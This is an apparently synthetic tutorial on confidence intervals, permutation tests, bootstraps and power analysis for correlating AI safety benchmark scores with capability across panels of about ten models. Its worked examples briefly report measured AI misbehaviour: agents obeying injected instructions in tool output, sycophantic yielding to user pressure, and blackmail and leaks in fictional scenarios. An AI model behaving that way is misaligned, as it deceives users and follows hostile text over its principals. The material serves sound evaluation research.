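# Statistical power and confidence intervals when AI safety metrics are compared across about ten models

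## Why safety scores are compared across models, and the terms needed

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test what an AI model knows or can do, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. Others test behaviour that matters for safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime, keeps to a correct answer when a user pushes back, or ignores instructions hidden in a web page. Researchers often run both kinds on the same set of models, called the panel, and look at how the two scores vary together across models.

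Researchers compare safety scores across models to answer two practical questions. People who choose models for products, or write rules for those products, want to know whether more capable models also score as safer or more robust (resistant to hostile or misleading input). People who build or cite a safety benchmark need to know whether it measures anything besides capability. If it doesn't, a developer can raise its safety score just by training a bigger model, then present the gain as progress on safety.

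Both questions are about differences between models, so the evidence for an answer grows with the number of models. Most panels have few models, often about ten, so the answers are far less certain than the thousands of test prompts would suggest.

### The "safetywashing" study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) set out a repeatable procedure for answering the second question, and much of the later work builds on it. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety gains.

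The researchers started with scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores, and each model's value on it became its capability score, ranging from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model. Next, they collected safety scores for the same models, oriented every metric so that higher meant safer, and correlated each one with the capability score. The same analysis of 27 base models, which predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants, gave broadly similar results.

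About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, correlated with the capability score at 0.82, and TruthfulQA, which checks for popular misconceptions, at 0.81. (A correlation of +1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.) Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks correlated at only about 0.68 on average, so by this measure the two safety tests looked like capability tests.

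Some robustness scores rose with capability and others fell. ANLI, a collection of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool the language models of the day, had a correlation with capability of 0.82. Three sets of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43, meaning that more capable models tended to resist them somewhat less well. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a stronger negative correlation, at −0.67. Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which safety tests track capability, and recommended that every new safety evaluation report its own capability correlation. They also warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

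These numbers are out of date. The panel consisted of downloadable models such as Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen 1.5, which are far behind current systems, and a correlation depends on the models in the panel as much as on the benchmark. Newer studies disagree on whether safety rises with capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports that it does, while *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers 15 models, reports that it does not.

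### How a capability index combines benchmarks

The 2024 procedure works on a complete grid, in which every model has taken every capability test. Such grids are rare because old benchmarks become too easy for new models, new benchmarks are too hard for old models, and researchers seldom go back to run the missing tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

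Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index of the research organisation Epoch AI, borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and ties them together with one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On the shallow one, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On the steep one, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the available scores.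 Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help to place benchmarks 1 and 3 on a common scale.

The zero and unit of that scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the informative middle range. Every model except the two anchors has a range of plausible values around its index score. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks, but the number changes over time. Epoch AI notes that each refit can slightly change the scores even of models with no new results, so a study that uses the index should record the date of its copy.

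Any such index assumes that one number can represent a model's general ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but defend it as the simplest one that works. It works because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that every pair of benchmarks it examined was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single number can still miss systematic differences between models. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

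Other indexes use hand-chosen weights instead of fitted ones. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for single professions that weight each capability by how often it comes up in that profession. Two indexes can therefore rank the same models differently, so "capability" in a correlation means whatever the chosen index measures.

### Why panels stay near ten

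Large panels of models exist for tests that only require a model to answer questions in text. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 77 models for HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and 82 for AIR-Bench 2024. Large panels are harder to find for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps.

Cost is the most obvious limit on these comparisons. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight of those benchmarks, but running one expensive model on a single benchmark cost $2,829. These figures cover one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would show how much the results vary from run to run, but would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000,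 according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

Even a well-funded study may not have access to every model it needs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, assembled up to 22 models for four agent-safety benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks require models with built-in tool support, and they covered 19 models and 5. Only 18 models had scores on all three of the better-covered benchmarks. Developers also withdraw older models, and outsiders can then add them to a panel only if the weights are downloadable. Models that are still available may change, since Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights without notice and keep the same name.

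Finally, few organisations train models near the frontier. The 22 models of Wang and colleagues came from nine developers, with six from OpenAI alone.

These problems are worst when a study needs several scores for each model, because it can use only the models that have all of them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later version of the same leaderboard, which had 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Nine of the 54 appeared on every benchmark. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran its own comparison of four agent-safety benchmarks with twelve models.

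### Two sample sizes: items and models

An item is one prompt, question or task in a benchmark. In an invented study, four models each receive 1,000 harmful requests, and the safety metric is the share of requests that each model refuses.

| Model | Capability score | Items answered | Items refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |
| B | 130 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
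| C | 140 | 1,000 | 660 | 66% |
| D | 150 | 1,000 | 790 | 79% |

The study tests four models on 1,000 items each. Adding items makes each model's safety score more precise. Model B's score of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 items, and the margin would be about 1 point with 10,000. But the relation between capability and safety has to be estimated across models. On a scatter plot of safety against capability, each model is one dot, and more items only make the heights of the existing dots more precise. Ten models that answer 1,000 prompts each produce 10,000 answers but only 10 dots from which to estimate the relation.

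The correlation of 0.83 in the table looks strong, but it would fall to 0.10 if we added a fifth model with a capability score of 160 and a safety score of 60%. We could not have predicted this drop by testing the first four models on another million prompts.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) illustrates both sample sizes, the number of models and the number of judgments per model. It asked six models to judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine under four conditions, for a total of 4,800 judgments. In one condition, the user falsely insisted that the model's first answer was wrong. The share of reviews that the models called genuine then rose by an average of about 11 percentage points (the paper's headline figure is 12.8, but its model-by-model figures average 11.2). Because this comparison is between each model's own answers,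 it draws on hundreds of judgments per model, and the increase is statistically well supported for these six models.

Jittham also asked whether models that start out more credulous yield to pressure more or less often. Because this question compares models, the 4,800 judgments provide only six data points, one per model. The correlation was −0.16, which Jittham calls inconclusive.

The same arithmetic applies to much larger benchmarks. For *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built 5,874 tasks to test whether models choose dangerous tools under pressure. They concluded, among other things, that this tendency is largely independent of general capability. The large number of tasks makes each model's score precise, but how far to trust that conclusion depends on how many models they tested, and which ones.

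### Correlation, interval, significance and power

Correlation has two common versions. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves and measures how close the dots lie to a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so one extreme score cannot dominate it. For models A to D the two nearly agree, at 0.83 and 0.80. With the fifth model they become 0.10 and −0.10, a negligible difference in a panel of five.

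The correlation computed from a panel is an estimate of the true correlation, which is the value we would get by scoring the whole class of models that the panel is meant to represent. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true correlation, calculated from the panel. If many teams each drew a new panel and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the six models above, Jittham gives an interval of roughly −0.85 to +0.70, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations. Intervals are narrower with ten models, but an observed correlation of 0.5 still has an interval from about −0.2 to almost 0.9.

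The p-value is how often a panel of this size would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true correlation were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Jittham's p-value was 0.77, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about three times in four. A significant result is evidence that the true correlation is not zero, but it does not establish how large the correlation is. A non-significant result is weaker evidence still, because a small panel can produce one both when there is no correlation and when there is a substantial one that the study failed to detect.

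Power is the probability that a study will reach significance when a true effect of a given size exists. It depends on the number of models and the size of the effect, and researchers can calculate it before testing anything. *STAMP* (2026), a study of methods for predicting how well image models cope with unfamiliar data, includes this calculation for a panel of 27 models. The study would detect a true rank correlation of 0.7 at least 96% of the time, and one of 0.5 about 68% of the time. With ten models, the power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 is only about 30%, so roughly seven in ten such studies would miss it.

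## Calculating the interval for a correlation across ten models

The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from work that R. A. Fisher published in 1915 and 1921. Calculating it requires only the correlation r and the number of models n, so anyone can do it for a published study that left the interval out.

### The Fisher interval

An interval of r plus or minus a margin of error works badly because the margin depends on the true correlation, ρ (rho), which nobody knows. If many teams each drew a new panel of n models, their values of r would vary with a standard deviation of roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n. The values would spread widely if ρ were near zero and bunch together if it were near 1. In the second case they would also be lopsided, because r cannot go above 1 but has plenty of room to fall.

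Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale. The transformation is

z = artanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The Fisher transformation from r to z barely changes correlations near zero but spreads out those near −1 and +1. Around any value r, it stretches distances by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), which cancels the (1 − ρ²) in the standard deviation of r. The standard deviation of z is therefore about the same whatever the true correlation, and the distribution of z is close to normal. A more exact calculation gives a standard deviation, or standard error, of 1/√(n − 3) for z.

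For ten models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln(1.5/0.5) = 0.549.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√(10 − 3) = 0.378.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, the distance that covers the middle 95% of a normal distribution: 0.549 ± 0.741, or −0.191 to 1.290.
4. Transform both ends back with r = tanh(z) = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1): −0.19 to 0.86.

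The same steps give these intervals for other correlations across ten models:

| Observed r | 95% interval | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 to 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | −0.41 to 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.18 |

For a negative correlation, swap the ends and reverse their signs. An r of −0.5 has an interval from −0.86 to 0.19.

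The intervals are lopsided except at r = 0. The one for 0.5 extends 0.69 below the estimate but only 0.36 above it, because the last step squeezes the upper part of the scale. Writing "0.5 ± 0.52" would therefore be misleading and would put the upper end above 1.

The table also shows where statistical significance begins. The standard test converts r to t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²). With ten models, the p-value is below 0.05 when t is beyond ±2.306, which corresponds to r beyond ±0.632. The Fisher interval excludes zero from almost the same point, r beyond ±0.630. A positive correlation that only just reaches significance has an interval from about 0 to 0.90.

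On normally distributed data, the formula is accurate even with only ten models. Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*, drew 1,000 simulated samples of ten at each of six true correlations from 0 to 0.9. Between 94.8% and 96.4% of the Fisher intervals contained the true value. They also found that r tends to be slightly closer to zero than the true correlation. The best-known correction for this bias would raise an observed 0.50 to 0.53 with ten models. Humphreys and colleagues advise against it because the corrected values vary more from sample to sample and the intervals do not become more accurate.

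### A real panel of ten

Wang and colleagues published scores that are good for practicing this calculation. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, running each model once on every benchmark it could take.

The four benchmarks test different things. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of past agent sessions and identifies the unsafe ones. InjecAgent hides a hostile instruction in text that a tool returns, and a fixed rule checks whether the agent obeys it. AgentHarm gives the agent 44 harmful multi-step tasks, and an AI grader scores how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. AgentDojo, which tests hidden instructions in a simulated workplace, covered too few models to compare. The other three benchmarks ranked the 18 models they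 had in common quite differently. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, and the worst score for recognising harmless R-Judge records as harmless, 0.04.

The example below correlates robustness on InjecAgent with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The InjecAgent score is the share of attacks that the model resisted on 300 items, counting only valid outputs. The GPQA scores are the developer-reported percentages in the main table of Wang and colleagues, who re-measured GPQA for their own capability analyses. The ten models with the highest reported GPQA scores resemble the panel of leading models that many studies use.

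| Model | GPQA (%) | InjecAgent robustness | Product of deviations | GPQA rank | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.87 | 1.77 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.3 | 0.71 | −0.63 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 0.76 | −0.01 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 0.90 | −0.62 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.94 | −1.37 | 7 | 1 |
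| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0 | 0.31 | 3.99 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1 | 0.92 | −1.37 | 9 | 2 |
| Nova-Pro | 46.9 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 10 | 9 |

To get Pearson's r, first subtract the average of each column from every score in it. The averages are 58.58 for GPQA and 0.775 for robustness. Then multiply each model's two deviations together, which gives the fourth column. A positive product means that the model is on the same side of both averages. The products sum to 5.14. The squared GPQA deviations sum to 935.5 and the squared robustness deviations to 0.342, so

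r = 5.14/√(935.5 × 0.342) = 0.29

On Fisher's scale this correlation is 0.296. Adding and subtracting 0.741 gives −0.445 to 1.037, which transforms back to an interval from −0.42 to 0.78. The p-value is about 0.42. The results from these ten models are compatible with a fairly strong tendency for models with better science scores to have better resistance, with no relation, and with a moderate tendency in the opposite direction.

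Most of the correlation of 0.29 comes from Llama-3.3-70B. It contributes 3.99 of the fourth column's total of 5.14, because it scored below average on GPQA and resisted far fewer attacks than any other model in the table. Without it, r falls to 0.08, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.70.

The correlation also depends on how we score invalid outputs. These are outputs for which the benchmark's rule could not tell whether the attack had worked. Counting them all as successful attacks raises r to 0.41, while counting them all as safe lowers it to 0.25. The Fisher interval doesn't account for that choice. It also treats the ten models as unrelated draws from a wider class, although five of them come from OpenAI. Related models provide less information than unrelated ones, so the real uncertainty is larger.

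### When the scores are not normally distributed

The Fisher formula assumes that the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the points on their scatter plot form an elliptical cloud. Safety scores often violate this assumption. For example, many models may score near 100% while a few score much lower.

Bishara and Hittner (2016), in *Confidence intervals for correlations when data are not normal*, measured how much this matters. They compared 11 kinds of interval in 920 scenarios that combined different sample sizes, true correlations, degrees of skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are, with 0 for a normal distribution). They simulated each scenario 10,000 times and recorded coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value. With ten observations and a true correlation of 0.5, four of the methods performed as follows:

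| Method | Both scores normal | One score normal | Neither normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 94.6% | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Spearman, adjusted Fisher formula | 94.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Rank-based normal scores | 94.7% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Observed imposed bootstrap | 95.0% | 97.1% | 97.5% |

The Fisher interval contained the true correlation close to the intended 95% of the time when at least one score was normally distributed. When neither was, coverage dropped to about 89%. It fell further with more data, to 82.3% with 160 observations, because the formula's standard error is wrong for such data at any sample size. In the most extreme scenario, coverage was 67.6%.

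The third method in the table replaces each score with the value that its rank would have in a normal distribution, then applies the ordinary Fisher formula. Like Spearman's correlation, it discards the original scale, so its result describes whether the two scores rise together rather than whether their relationship is linear.

Bishara and Hittner suggest avoiding the Fisher interval if both scores have a sample skewness beyond ±1, or if both have a sample kurtosis above 2. In the ten-model example, robustness has a skewness of −1.8 and a kurtosis of 3.1, while GPQA has a skewness of 0.6 and a kurtosis of −0.9. Only robustness is outside the limits, so the Fisher interval is acceptable under this rule. This suggests that the interval's coverage over repeated studies should be acceptable, but most of the correlation in this study still comes from Llama-3.3-70B.

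### Intervals for rank correlations

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r calculated on the ranks. In the example, three models tie at 0.87 for fourth, fifth and sixth place on robustness, so each gets rank 5, and the correlation is 0.02. Many textbooks give a shortcut formula based on the squared differences between ranks, but it is exact only without ties, and here it gives 0.03. The tie comes from rounding. Wang and colleagues' appendix gives the scores to one more decimal place, and with those the correlation is 0.05. The differences between these three values are negligible compared with the width of the interval.

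Researchers calculate that interval in the same way as Fisher's but with a larger standard error, because a correlation between ranks varies somewhat more from panel to panel. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed the version in most common use:

standard error = √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3))

where r is now the Spearman correlation. For the ten models this gives an interval from −0.62 to 0.64. The adjustment is negligible here but grows with the correlation. For a Spearman correlation of 0.7 across ten models, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.93, where the Fisher formula would give 0.13 to 0.92. An older version, which Bishara and Hittner used for the Spearman row in their table, replaces the top of the fraction with 1.06. For the example it gives −0.63 to 0.65, so there is little reason to worry about which one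 a study uses.

A sample of ten calls for further caution because Bonett and Wright tested their formula only on samples of 25 or more, as Ruscio (2008) notes in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*. Ruscio also replaces 1.96 with the larger multiplier that statisticians use for small samples, because earlier simulations had found that the narrower intervals missed the true value too often when scores fell into a few categories. With ten models, the multiplier is 2.306 and the interval widens to between −0.69 and 0.71.

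*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) supports working on Fisher's scale. In its simulations, intervals calculated directly from a rank correlation were sometimes inaccurate for small samples and strong correlations, and the Fisher transformation improved them. The paper advises against using Pearson's r to test whether two scores are related at all. Rank correlations did about as well on normal data and often much better on other data.

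Across all 18 models, the Spearman correlation is 0.29, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.67. Adding eight models reduced the interval's half-width from 0.63 to 0.44, but the interval still includes zero.

Pearson's r for the ten models is also 0.29, but this is a coincidence, since Pearson's r for all 18 is 0.41. Researchers should choose between the two measures before looking at the results, because picking the larger correlation afterwards overstates the evidence.

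### Permutation tests

A permutation test produces a p-value without assuming any particular distribution. It keeps the GPQA scores fixed, rearranges the robustness scores among the ten models in every possible order, and recalculates the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of orders in which the correlation is at least as far from zero as the real one. If robustness is unrelated to GPQA, and the models are interchangeable apart from their scores, every order was equally likely and the p-value is exact.

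Ten models have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, which a computer can work through quickly. For larger panels, a random sample of shuffles is enough. In the example, swapping the three models tied at 0.87 leaves the column unchanged, so only 604,800 orders are distinct. The ties require no correction, because the shuffled columns contain the same ties as the real one.

Without ties, the smallest p-value a two-sided test of a rank correlation can produce is 2/n!, because only two of the n! possible orderings, perfect agreement and perfect reversal, give the most extreme correlation. For ten models this minimum is about one in 1.8 million, so it is not an obstacle. For five models it is 0.017, and for four it is 0.083, so a four-model study cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level even if the two rankings match perfectly.

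Readers can judge many results without a computer, because across all the shuffles Pearson's r has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of exactly 1/√(n − 1), whatever the scores are. For ten models, the standard deviation is 0.33. The observed 0.29 is less than one standard deviation from zero, so the shuffles often produce correlations of that size.

Permutation tests are most useful for small panels whose scores are far from normally distributed. *Testing the Significance of a Correlation With Nonnormal Data* (Bishara and Hittner, 2012) reports simulations in which the permutation test often outperformed the alternatives, including several bootstrap tests, when samples were extremely non-normal and had ten or fewer observations. But the test doesn't make a small panel more sensitive. With normal data, ten observations and a true correlation of 0.5, Humphreys and colleagues found that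 the permutation test and the standard test each reached significance 32% of the time, compared with 34% for the test based on Fisher's z.

The main drawback is that the test yields a p-value but no interval, so it does not show how large the correlation might be. Simple shuffling also cannot test any value except zero, because it destroys whatever relation exists. Hutson (2019), in *A robust Pearson correlation test for a general point null*, describes a bootstrap-based test of whether the data are compatible with a nonzero true correlation, such as 0.5.

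### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap treats the panel as a stand-in for the whole class of models. A computer draws ten models from the panel at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the correlation for that sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting correlations.

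The corrected version, known as BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), shifts those two cut-off points. The shift depends on how far the original correlation is from the middle of the bootstrap results and on skewness, which the computer estimates by leaving out one observation at a time. Ruscio gives an example with 50 observations and a Spearman correlation of 0.72. The percentile interval ran from 0.53 to 0.86 and the BCa interval from 0.49 to 0.84. The true value was 0.50, so only the BCa interval contained it.

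Ten models represent a whole class of models poorly, however. A bootstrap sample of ten contains only 6.5 different models on average. In the InjecAgent example, about 35% of the samples would omit Llama-3.3-70B, while others would include it two or three times. The bootstrap results would therefore mix two quite different situations, and the interval would depend heavily on how often that model was drawn.

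Simulations confirm that the bootstrap has no general advantage at this sample size. Humphreys and colleagues found that BCa intervals from ten normal observations had coverage of about 95% when the true correlation was 0.5 or less. Coverage fell to 93% at a true correlation of 0.7 and 92% at 0.9, while the Fisher interval stayed at 95%. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were often too short across Bishara and Hittner's 2016 scenarios. The observed imposed bootstrap did better. It pairs every value of one score with every value of the other, which makes 100 pairs from ten models, adjusts the pairs to have the observed correlation, and draws its samples from them. With ten observations, it was conservative, with coverage of about 97% when one or both scores were not normal.

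For larger panels, the bootstrap is a good check on the formula. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied whether more capable models make worse forecasts of quantities that grow fast and may then collapse. In one test across 28 models, the Spearman correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.42, with a bootstrap interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The Bonett-Wright formula gives −0.69 to −0.04, which is nearly the same. (With ten models, the same correlation would have an interval from −0.84 to 0.31.)

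The bootstrap and the formula sometimes give different intervals. Wang and colleagues correlated capability with how well 21 models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44, with a bootstrap interval from −0.85 to 0.09, while the formula gives −0.74 to 0.01.

For Pearson's r, such a gap often points to an outlier. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses a deliberately awkward data set of 17 observations with a correlation of 0.49. The formula gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.79, which would count as significant. The bootstrap interval is wider, from −0.19 to 0.87, because a few extreme points account for much of the correlation. When the intervals differ this much, the next step is to check the scatter plot.

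### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval is a range in which the true correlation probably lies, given the data. People often wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way. To calculate a Bayesian interval, the researcher must first state a prior, meaning how plausible each possible correlation was before the study. *Analytic Posteriors for Pearson's Correlation Coefficient* (2015) gives exact formulas for the updated plausibilities under a large family of priors.

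A flat prior treats every correlation from −1 to +1 as equally plausible. With the ten models' r of 0.29, it gives a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.69 and a probability of about 77% that the true correlation is positive. The interval is slightly narrower than Fisher's because the flat prior gives very little weight to correlations close to −1 and +1, which take up only a small part of the range.

An informative prior has more influence. Suppose that a researcher expects most correlations of this kind to be modest, and expresses this as a normal distribution on Fisher's scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. That puts 95% of the prior probability between correlations of −0.53 and 0.53. Combining it with the data takes a weighted average, in which each weight is one divided by the square of the standard deviation or standard error. The data have a weight of n − 3 = 7 and the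 prior has a weight of 1/0.3² = 11.1. The combined estimate is

z = (7 × 0.296 + 11.1 × 0)/(7 + 11.1) = 0.114

with a standard deviation of 1/√18.1 = 0.235. On the correlation scale the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.52, and the probability of a positive correlation drops to about 69%.

The interval is much narrower because of the prior, which influences it more than the data from the ten models do. A prior this strong needs good evidence, but the evidence on safety benchmarks contradicts it. The correlations with capability in Ren and colleagues' 2024 study ranged from −0.67 to 0.82, well outside the range that this prior favours. A study that uses an informative prior should explain where it came from and also report the flat-prior interval.

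### Leaving out one model at a time

The simplest check on a small panel is to recalculate the correlation ten times, leaving out a different model each time. In the InjecAgent example, Pearson's r ranges from 0.08 without Llama-3.3-70B to 0.41 without Qwen-2.5-72B. Omitting any other model leaves r at 0.18 or higher.

Spearman's correlation is less steady here than Pearson's, even though ranks limit how extreme a model can be. Spearman's ranges from −0.32 without Nova-Pro to 0.24 without Qwen-2.5-72B, so its sign can depend on a single model. With only ten ranks, a model near the bottom on both scores still strongly affects a rank correlation.

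The check identifies influential models, which readers need to know about. An influential model's score may be correct, so a poor fit with the other nine is no reason to delete it. Llama-3.3-70B followed most of the injected instructions in its valid outputs, and the other two Llama models among the 18 scored about as badly, at 0.32 and 0.35. Removing it would hide a real difference between developers' models. It is sensible to report the result with and without it, and to check its outputs for scoring errors.

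A leave-one-out range is not a confidence interval, though papers sometimes present it as conclusive. It shows how much the correlation changes when one of the ten models is dropped, whereas a confidence interval has to allow for a completely new panel. The jackknife estimates a standard error from the leave-one-out values by multiplying their standard deviation by √(n − 1). For the ten Pearson values, a standard deviation of 0.097 becomes a standard error of 0.29, which gives a 95% interval with a half-width of 1.96 × 0.29 = 0.57. The half-width of the Fisher interval is 0.60, so the two methods roughly agree, and both intervals are far wider than the leave-one-out range of 0.08 to 0.41.

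The same caution applies when researchers leave out one developer at a time, which is a better test for panels with several related models. Wang and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm across 19 models, and it stayed between −0.51 and −0.23 whichever developer they removed. The Bonett-Wright interval runs from −0.69 to 0.16, so a new panel could reverse the sign even though it is stable within this one.

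### Tied, skewed and saturated scores

Pearson's r with its Fisher interval is a sound choice for measuring a straight-line relation when the scores have few ties and at most one variable is skewed. If both variables are skewed, or if only the order of the models matters, Spearman's correlation with the Bonett-Wright interval is safer. With ten models, an exact permutation p-value and the leave-one-out range are easy to add. The bootstrap is better as a check than as the main interval.

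A few ties do no harm as long as tied models share their average rank. Many ties are a bigger problem, and they are common when a benchmark has few items or a coarse scoring scale. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) tested several bootstrap intervals on whole-number data. With ten observations and true correlations of up to 0.5, the average interval for Spearman's correlation covered more than half of the possible range from −1 to 1 under nearly every method. Coverage came close to 95% only with about 50 observations or more. Ruscio found that BCa intervals usually did at least as well as the formulas when scores fell into four or five categories, but his smallest samples had 25 observations. For ten heavily tied scores, the permutation p-value is more trustworthy than any of the intervals.

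No statistical method can correct a ceiling effect, where many models get the top score. When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single jailbreak template, 11 refused every harmful request. Those 11 models form 55 of the 231 possible pairs, and the test could not show which model in each of those pairs was safer. The researchers solved the problem by averaging scores over three templates, which left no model at the ceiling.

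## Setting the number of models before the study

A team that has not yet chosen its models can solve the interval formulas for the number it needs. It should plan for power if it only wants to know whether two scores are correlated and in which direction, and for precision, meaning an interval of a chosen width, if it wants to know how strong the correlation is.

*Sample Size Planning for Statistical Power and Accuracy in Parameter Estimation* (Maxwell, Kelley and Rausch, 2008) illustrates the difference with two psychology studies. In the first, researchers paid people either $1 or $20 and asked them to rate a boring task. Competing theories predicted opposite results, so the direction of the effect mattered much more than its size. In the second, researchers examined how well scores on an entrance exam predict success in graduate school. Nobody expected a negative correlation, so only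 its size was in doubt.

Some safety comparisons are about the direction of a correlation, such as whether more capable models resist jailbreaks better or worse. Others are about its size, such as whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. In that case, a correlation with capability of 0.2 and one of 0.9 lead to opposite conclusions, even though both are positive.

### How many models detect a correlation

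On Fisher's scale, the observed correlation varies around artanh(ρ) with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), and it is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The power to detect a positive true correlation ρ is therefore about

power = Φ(√(n − 3) × artanh(ρ) − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. (The full calculation adds the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.) For ten models and a true correlation of 0.5, the bracket is 2.646 × 0.549 − 1.96 = −0.51, and 31% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

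| True correlation | Power with 10 models | Power with 18 models | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.22 | about 85 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.57 | about 29 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.92 | about 14 |

By the same formula, the smallest correlation that a panel of n models can detect with 80% power is tanh(2.80/√(n − 3)). The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the point below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies. The smallest detectable correlation is about 0.79 with ten models and about 0.62 with 18, the number that Wang and colleagues could compare across three agent-safety benchmarks.

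Few safety metrics correlate with capability that strongly. The correlations for Ren and colleagues' jailbreak sets were −0.28 to −0.43. If those were the true values, a study of ten models would detect them only about 12% to 23% of the time.

*Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, repeats a rule of thumb that 8/r² observations give at least 80% power, where r is the correlation. That means 89 models for r = 0.3 and 32 for r = 0.5, slightly more than the formula gives.

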